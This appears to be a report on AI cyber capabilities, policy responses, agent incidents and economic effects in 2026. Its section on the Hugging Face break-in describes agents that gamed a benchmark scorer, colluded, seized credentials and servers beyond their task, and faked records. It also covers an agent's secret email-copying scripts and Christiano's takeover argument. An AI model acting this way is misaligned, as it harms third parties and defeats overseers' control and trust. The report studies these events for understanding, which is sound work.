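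Other critics questioned Anthropic's evidence. The company had reported that Mythos could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for its previous model. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked critical parts of its defences. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did.

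AISI's results don't settle Schneier's point, since its ranges test whole attacks, not just the search for flaws. They do show that by May, at least the first version of Mythos had little or no lead over GPT-5.5. Holding Mythos back could therefore gain only limited time. In July, AISI estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap applies to hacking, models as capable as Mythos would have become freely available between about August and November 2026, and no company could have withdrawn them.

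### The meeting with bank chiefs

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of America's largest banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett publicly confirmed the meeting and said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

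Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone discussed AGI. The officials were worried about what one model could already do and what similar models would soon do. Warning the executives took little effort, because most of them were in Washington for another meeting. The warning would have been sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated somewhat. None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to banks, although one browser attack could have let a hostile website read data from a victim's bank.

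The meeting is also modest evidence against the view that the alarm was only marketing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that label in court, so the administration had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic's products. The Bank of Canada met with the country's major lenders about Mythos the same week.

Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to the restricted release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision and said only that it had been talking to officials. The legal commentary *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, also says that Anthropic decided after its internal tests and then worked with the government on access. Either way, the United States had no standing procedure for such a case in April.

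### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to give the government early access to their models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

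To improve defence, the order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. It directed the government's cybersecurity agency to make defensive tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The order mentions neither AGI nor Mythos, though Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* links it to the alarm that Mythos had caused in government and on Wall Street. The order covers models according to their hacking ability, regardless of how general they are, so a specialised program that was very good at hacking and nothing else could qualify. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies its rules on systemic risk only to general models.

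The order would be just as reasonable if AGI never arrived, but it is weak. Participation is voluntary, and under its terms nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Earlier drafts included 90 days of access, and Trump postponed the signing after industry complained about overregulation (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). A month is long enough to test a model and warn the most exposed organisations, but probably too short to repair much of the world's software.

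Officials also intervened in less orderly ways. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fear of cyberattacks had already led them to "improvised regulation" twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The description of a podcast episode, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* (2026), mentions an export-control directive that appears to have been part of the first intervention. If so, the government used compulsory powers in the same month it promised not to create a compulsory system.

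### Hassabis's standards body

Of the main responses to AI hacking in 2026, only Demis Hassabis's openly started from AGI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, a more demanding definition than his company usually uses. He mentioned the cybersecurity challenges posed by leading models as one of the risks that already existed. He expected biological and nuclear threats to follow, and then the problem of controlling AI that improves itself.

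He proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and independent experts would sit on the board. The body would test models for hacking ability, biological risks and signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, leading models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

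Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the proposed AI watchdog running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within a week, Microsoft head Satya Nadella and several other technology executives had endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum*, 2026).

Most of the testing would be worthwhile even without AGI. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects, and it did not cite AGI as a reason. The power to coordinate a slowdown is different, because a hacking risk from one model might justify delaying that model, but a reason to slow the whole industry would more likely come from fear of what the next few generations of models could do.

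The proposal also has a gap in its coverage of hacking risk, because it would apply only to models that pass benchmark thresholds, which the body would keep raising as AI improved. If an open-weight model matched the April 2026 version of Mythos half a year later, it might fall below the threshold by then, even though it could attack a weakly defended network just as well. Raising the thresholds makes sense if the main worry is the approach to AGI, since the most advanced models are the ones to watch, but a fixed level of ability would be a better test for hacking.

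### OpenAI rates Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's December 2023 framework had set levels of this kind. The company later began to plan as though each new model could reach the second-highest level, "High" (OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*), and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed the model had reached that level.

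A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

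These targets had the kinds of protection that the Firefox test lacked, so the results are more worrying than the earlier ones for Mythos. But OpenAI ran the assessment itself, and the examples it published concern browsers and an operating system. Outsiders can't tell from them whether Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems. As with the biological ratings of 2025, OpenAI chose the more burdensome conclusion. It delayed parts of the model's development and initially limited its advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

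*Path to Astra* argues entirely from measured ability and doesn't mention AGI. Two days later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of the same model. The safety decision would have been the same if he had said that AGI was 50 years away. The expectation of AGI mattered mainly in 2023, when OpenAI wrote the framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the July break-in by its own agents and rapid progress in its internal research as further reasons for stronger safeguards. The second reason concerns risks further in the future than the Astra rating does.

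### Whether attackers or defenders gained more

Sayash Kapoor compares AI models such as Mythos with earlier bug-finding tools, which helped defenders more than attackers. One such tool is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would benefit. Some attackers did, but fuzzers are now routinely used to protect open-source software. Anthropic's security researchers made the same comparison in April. They expected defenders to gain more in the long run, but warned that attackers could have the advantage at first.

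Better search might favour defence because it makes attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes past bug-hunting as sparse sampling, in which skilled labour was scarce and serious flaws were plentiful. In an invented example, if a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, fixing the defenders' 10 removes on average only 1 per cent of the flaws the attackers found. If AI lets each side find 900, the fixes remove on average 90 per cent. The essay still predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because fixes take time to reach the people who need them.

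The comparison with fuzzers is weakest on this point, because a fuzzer finds a fault but leaves a person to work out how to exploit it, whereas Mythos could often do both. AI can also work out from a published fix what fault it repaired, so attackers can use the fix against anyone who hasn't installed it. In September, Schneier (2026) agreed with Microsoft that the time available for installing a fix had shrunk to "immediately".

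The early figures from Glasswing show the same bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 said that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of them and found that more than 90 per cent were real (Help Net Security's *Anthropic*). This is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing flaws, though a real flaw may be less serious than first rated.

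Far fewer had been fixed. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by then, and they had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. They were also dealing with many poor bug reports from other AI systems. A low figure was to be expected only a few weeks after disclosure began, but it suggests that defenders needed extra time more than extra discoveries.

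Outsiders could check only some of this. Schneier complained in his comments on the update that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project at the security firm VulnCheck, found that a public ledger of disclosures went months without an update. There are good reasons not to publish a flaw before someone has fixed it, but they don't explain that delay.

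Firefox is the best example of a benefit. Schneier writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that its developer, Mozilla, used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them. Schneier had doubts about Glasswing, but by September he regarded AI bug-finding as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expected the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising and then to fall as AI ran out of flaws to find, but he didn't know when.

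There is also evidence of harm. Google's threat researchers concluded with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to discover and exploit an unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many websites require at login. The newsletter Resilient Cyber called it the first documented case of its kind. One case shows that criminals can do this, but not how often they do. A count of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many break-ins the repairs prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws. A better measure would be whether successful intrusions and the resulting losses departed from their previous trend after April.

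Meanwhile, Anthropic was widening access to such models. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project, and in October it opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals in three tiers.

Nothing measured by the autumn of 2026 was close to the scale people mean by transformative AI. Anthropic put the cost of all cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, about 0.5% of the world's output. If AI doubled that cost, the additional loss would be enormous for the victims but small compared with the Industrial Revolution, let alone the change "10x" as large that Hassabis expects from AGI. A successful attack on a power grid or a payment system could do much more damage than an annual average suggests, but the evidence from Glasswing and AISI's undefended ranges does not show how likely that is.

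The change may prove transformative in the narrow sense, meaning practically irreversible in one field. Software companies can't return to a time when a flaw could go unnoticed for 27 years because few people had the skill to look for it. Whether computers become safer depends on how quickly people repair and update them, and by then that speed had improved much less than the ability to find flaws.

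## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what they show about future loss of control

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it had been testing had broken into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Until that summer, most evidence that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes had come from staged laboratory tests. Some people who expect AGI soon saw the break-in as an early version of something much worse, while many security specialists considered it a badly run test.

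### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof, and was told that only attacks using the flaw named in the task would count. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. Some of these are probably impossible because the named flaw isn't enough for a working attack.

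OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had begun communicating. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

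The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained passwords and other credentials, reached a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of taking over one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also drafted a change to Hugging Face's code, which never took effect. Separately, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

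METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected to be disqualified when the scorer checked their records. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of solutions. METR thinks this mattered less, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a high score, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

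METR inferred these motives from the models' written reasoning. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway because the results might help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined. At least one refused and called the others' actions malicious (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*). METR also found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' records. These were small trials, and the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer. There was little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

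The investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove confidential details from what they published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow period. There was so much material that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR's counts are fairly reliable because it traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them, but its account of why the agents acted is less certain.

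### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem on a smaller scale, counting 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs of its own cyber tests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) cites the institute's report as a case of agents using Anthropic's models to deceive people.

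By the time METR called for independent investigations of such events, it had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many millions of runs passed without trouble.

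The incidents only partly fit the usual meaning of "loss of control". A United Nations scientific panel described it in September as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI failed to direct and constrain its agents, but it was able to stop them. The agents kept going until 20 July because nobody at OpenAI had understood what they were doing. Once staff understood, they shut down the tests and removed the agents' accounts within about a day.

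### Christiano's argument for a takeover risk

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, made the most developed argument about what these events imply for AGI. In the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures he gave in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than one person fighting the American military. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

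His argument can be reconstructed as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies train AI systems to get high scores, and the systems increasingly cheat when cheating raises the score.
2. In July, hundreds of such systems broke into other people's computers for the sake of a score.
3. Nobody has a dependable remedy. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.
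4. Within a few years, and perhaps within one, AI may be far better than people at almost everything.
5. A system that capable could secure its scores by taking control away from the people who set them, and people could not stop it.
6. So there is a high risk that AI will take over.

The July incident is direct evidence for the first two premises and some evidence for the third, but it is not evidence about when far more capable AI will arrive. To apply his argument to the successors of July's agents, Christiano must also assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI improves without large sudden jumps, and that the tendency to cheat will persist as AI improves.

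80,000 Hours, a careers charity that published the lectures, summarises his comparison by saying that the hack followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted takeover. The agents conspired, gained access they weren't supposed to have, and ended up controlling the machines that were running their own test. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano had told reporters in October that the harms so far were "very small-scale", but that similar behaviour by very powerful systems might do irreversible damage (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

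The summary understates how much the missing parts matter. An agent trying to get a good mark on one test has no reason to take over a government, and July's agents mostly stopped when their runs ended. Christiano answers that a sufficiently capable system would see that people might undo its success, and so would have a reason to remove their ability to do it. The blogger Zvi, who largely shares Christiano's fears, calls this step a key point of disagreement in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The post lists several ways such an incident could end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest, it might decline to go so far because of the risk, or people might notice in time.

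Christiano's estimates changed considerably during the autumn. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives his September figures. The later figures come from the lectures and from *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Date | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None stated | 4% |
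| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None stated | 15% |
| November | AI takeover, at any time | Companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| November | Loss of control within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Loss of control within one year | Companies go at full speed without precautions that slow them | Well above 10% |
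| November | Superintelligence within one year | Development does not slow | About one in three |

He stresses that all such numbers are subjective, because no model could produce them and there are no similar past events to count. His numbers are roughly consistent with each other. If the chance of superintelligence within a year is one in three, and a rushed superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, the chance of a takeover in that year is about 17 per cent. Someone who accepts the 50 per cent figure but thinks superintelligence has only a 2 per cent chance of arriving that soon would get 1 per cent. Most of the alarm about the coming year therefore comes from the forecast of AI progress, and the break-in doesn't show whether that forecast is right.

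Christiano offers other evidence for the forecast. On a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI did about 40 per cent acceptably by November, up from less than 2 per cent a year earlier. He also thinks mathematics advanced more in October, with AI's help, than in the previous decade. He now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up from a half, though with low confidence. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he considers whether AI research will advance as mathematics has. He admits that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on scarce computing power, but points out that companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it.

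### The case that OpenAI ran a bad test

The competing explanation does not depend on a forecast. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let them work for days with safeguards off, and connected them all to an insecure shared service. On this view, a company can prevent similar break-ins by controlling what its systems can reach. The argument clearly relates to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and the power people give it.

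IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the warnings OpenAI missed. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed by the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a run of ExploitGym, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI fixed what it thought was the problem and restarted the tests three days later, before its security managers understood that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same criticism. A well-run security team might have prevented the break-in without solving any problem in AI theory.

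The impossible tasks also contributed heavily to the incident. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so any given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario". In preliminary experiments, it found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when given the instructions and software that its customers use.

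But better tests would remove only one cause. People often ask for things that can't be done, such as a report based on figures that nobody collected, and a company that uses agents for ordinary work can't filter out every such request. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they had been working, which is worrying because the industry is trying to build agents that work for weeks. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If the failure rate fell from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company with a million runs a day would still have ten failures a day. One failure can involve many agents, as in July, when a single agent started the main exchange of messages and hundreds of others followed.

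OpenAI's review of its training is the strongest evidence against treating the July break-ins as just a security failure. During at least one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often and were sometimes rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more frequent. OpenAI had therefore been accidentally teaching the behaviour for some time before anyone at Hugging Face noticed it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security.

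Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that a perfect test environment might have contained the agents, but argues that the outcome should still be called misaligned AI going rogue. An instruction to solve a problem doesn't include permission to steal from another company. That seems right, although it doesn't follow that the agents would want to run the world. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The two explanations overlap, since July's agents were both misaligned and badly contained. The main disagreement is over whether containment will keep working as AI becomes more capable.

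### Evidence that could decide between them

If containment is the main issue, incidents should become rarer once companies have secured their systems, even as their models improve. Researchers could also give new models impossible tasks in an isolated environment, tell them plainly what is off limits, and see whether they report failure. If nearly all of them did, the problem would look manageable with ordinary engineering.

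Christiano's view would gain support if agents broke rules in everyday work while safeguards were on and they could have done the tasks honestly. It would gain more if agents started hiding things from people as well as from automated scorers, or tried to keep their access after a task ended. Both were among the things missing in July. A rise in such behaviour among models trained not to cheat would be especially worrying, because it would suggest that the training was teaching them to hide what they do.

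The autumn provided a little evidence for each side. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in training still contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach, but OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. That case looks more like concealment from people, but OpenAI suspected, without being sure, that it was a side effect of training models to resist hidden malicious instructions.

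One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last. Nobody can know that in advance, but the suggestion fairly describes the evidence dilemma, since people might not survive to act on the observation that would prove Christiano right.

### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's first response, on 25 July, was to stop all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

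These pauses would have made sense even if AGI were impossible. Both companies' agents had broken into other people's systems, and OpenAI had evidence that its training was making such behaviour more common. A chemical company that found a leak would likewise stop the process until it understood the cause. The delay to OpenAI's largest run was based somewhat more on expectations about the future, because the model it was meant to produce did not exist yet.

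The September pause was broader. After the chatbot incident, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. News outlets linked the pause to different past events, the Press Trust of India to the chatbot incident and the Associated Press to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

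A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. This is the clearest case of a decision that could be justified without believing in AGI, because customers give agents access to email, files and sometimes money, and an agent that exceeds its authority is a defective product. The decision is hard to dismiss as publicity, since OpenAI gave up revenue and prestige during a close race.

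At least part of the September pause must have ended by late November. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was selling shares to the public for the first time (Zvi, in *AI #195*).

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of AI progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what others did. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

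Present evidence alone makes a strong case for embedded evaluators. METR could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI invited it, and only within limits that OpenAI had accepted. One reader of METR's findings argued on the forum LessWrong that outsiders should have the kind of access that American investigators get after an air crash, by law if necessary. OpenAI isn't in a good position to object to such access, because it failed to notice hundreds of its own agents attacking another firm.

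The break-ins justified stopping particular models until their developers had fixed them, but they don't show that every company should advance more slowly. Amodei bases his case for coordinating the industry's pace on a forecast. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, was "starting to happen across the industry", and he feared that safety work would fall behind. Christiano goes further and wants companies to pause improvements in their methods until they can protect their models and research from theft. He argues that if a rival stole a superintelligent system during a pause, the careful company could no longer safely wait. These arguments make little sense to someone who expects AI to improve at an ordinary pace, and Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page dismisses Amodei's proposal as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control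 of AI".

Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Christiano says they reached a conclusion similar to his own but could not publish the data behind it. By November, OpenAI had appointed evaluators, whom Zvi described as "somewhat embedded", but there was no sign of an agreed limit on the pace of development. Outsiders can now see more than they could in July, but the public still cannot check the most important figures.

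### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

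Only the accord's name depends on expecting superintelligence. Its measures include auditors and board committees, which banks and drug companies have had for decades, and a firm whose software had broken into other firms would need them whatever it expected of AI in 2030. These measures might well have helped in July, when warnings failed to reach the people who could have acted on them. They would do little against superintelligence, since an annual audit would presumably not stop a system that could defeat a government. If the signatories believed in that danger, they agreed to far too little. If they did not, an ordinary law on corporate controls would have been more useful.

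On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and polices competition, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC can ask whether a company's claims about safety were true, or whether its conduct harmed people, without predicting what the company's next model will be able to do. The same is true of the formal proceedings that the European Commission was reportedly preparing in December.

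## Employment and output: how large the economic effects are so far

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's survey defined AI as transformative once it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Job losses as of 2026 are far below that threshold, since the largest that economists have tentatively linked to AI is about 1 per cent of jobs, even if AI caused all of it. By contrast, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems already matched or beat professionals nearly half the time.

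### Why a large gain can disappear

Benchmark scores, task speed, adoption, output and employment measure different things. A benchmark score shows how well AI does tasks specified in advance. Task speed is how much faster people finish a task with AI, and adoption is usually the share of firms that use AI at all. Output is the amount of goods and services the economy produces, and employment is the number of people with paid work.

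In a hypothetical example, AI can do half of all office tasks to a professional standard, but only a fifth of firms use it, and they use it for a tenth of their work. AI is then used for 2 per cent of all work. If it halves the time this work takes, it saves 1 per cent of working hours. Firms may use those hours to produce more instead of cutting staff, in which case employment doesn't fall.

AI's effect on programmers' speed varies widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. But in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, AI made them 19 per cent slower.

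### Adoption among American firms

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had, according to the policy group Employ America. The question then covered only AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau widened it to include any business function, so the older figures can't be compared with the newer ones.

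The share of firms using AI rose from about 18 to about 22 per cent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in four to five years. A firm counts as a user even if it has only had a chatbot draft a few emails, so that date would be a poor guide to when AI might do half the work.

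In a later survey, covering late September and early October 2026, the share was 24.6 per cent, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 (Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the chart has a break where the Bureau reworded its question. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that businesses with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7 per cent over six surveys.

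Other measures of AI adoption are higher. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure apparently comes from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers may not be typical of American businesses. The Census Bureau's sample is much more representative, but managers who answer its survey may not know which AI tools their staff use.

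Short-run trends in these figures have misled people once before. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11 per cent, with sharp falls at the largest firms. That estimate came from the old Census question. On the wider question, adoption rose in firms of every size during 2026. The old wording may have missed much of firms' AI use, or adoption may have paused and then resumed.

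Few firms connect AI with job cuts. Only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of AI, and two thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to help people with their tasks. These figures come from *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion that summarises a Census paper covering late 2025 and early 2026. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

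### From code to finished software

AI should affect output first in software, because programmers adopted it early and it is good at their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

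They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

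Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues say this is because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, a low value that means one cannot easily replace the other.

A simplified version with a single stage, in which code and human effort count equally, shows how much this matters. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

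output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

where code, effort and output all start at 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. With 2.8 times as much code it rises by 24 per cent, and with unlimited code it would rise by only 26 per cent. More code is almost useless after a certain point unless AI also takes over some of the reviewing.

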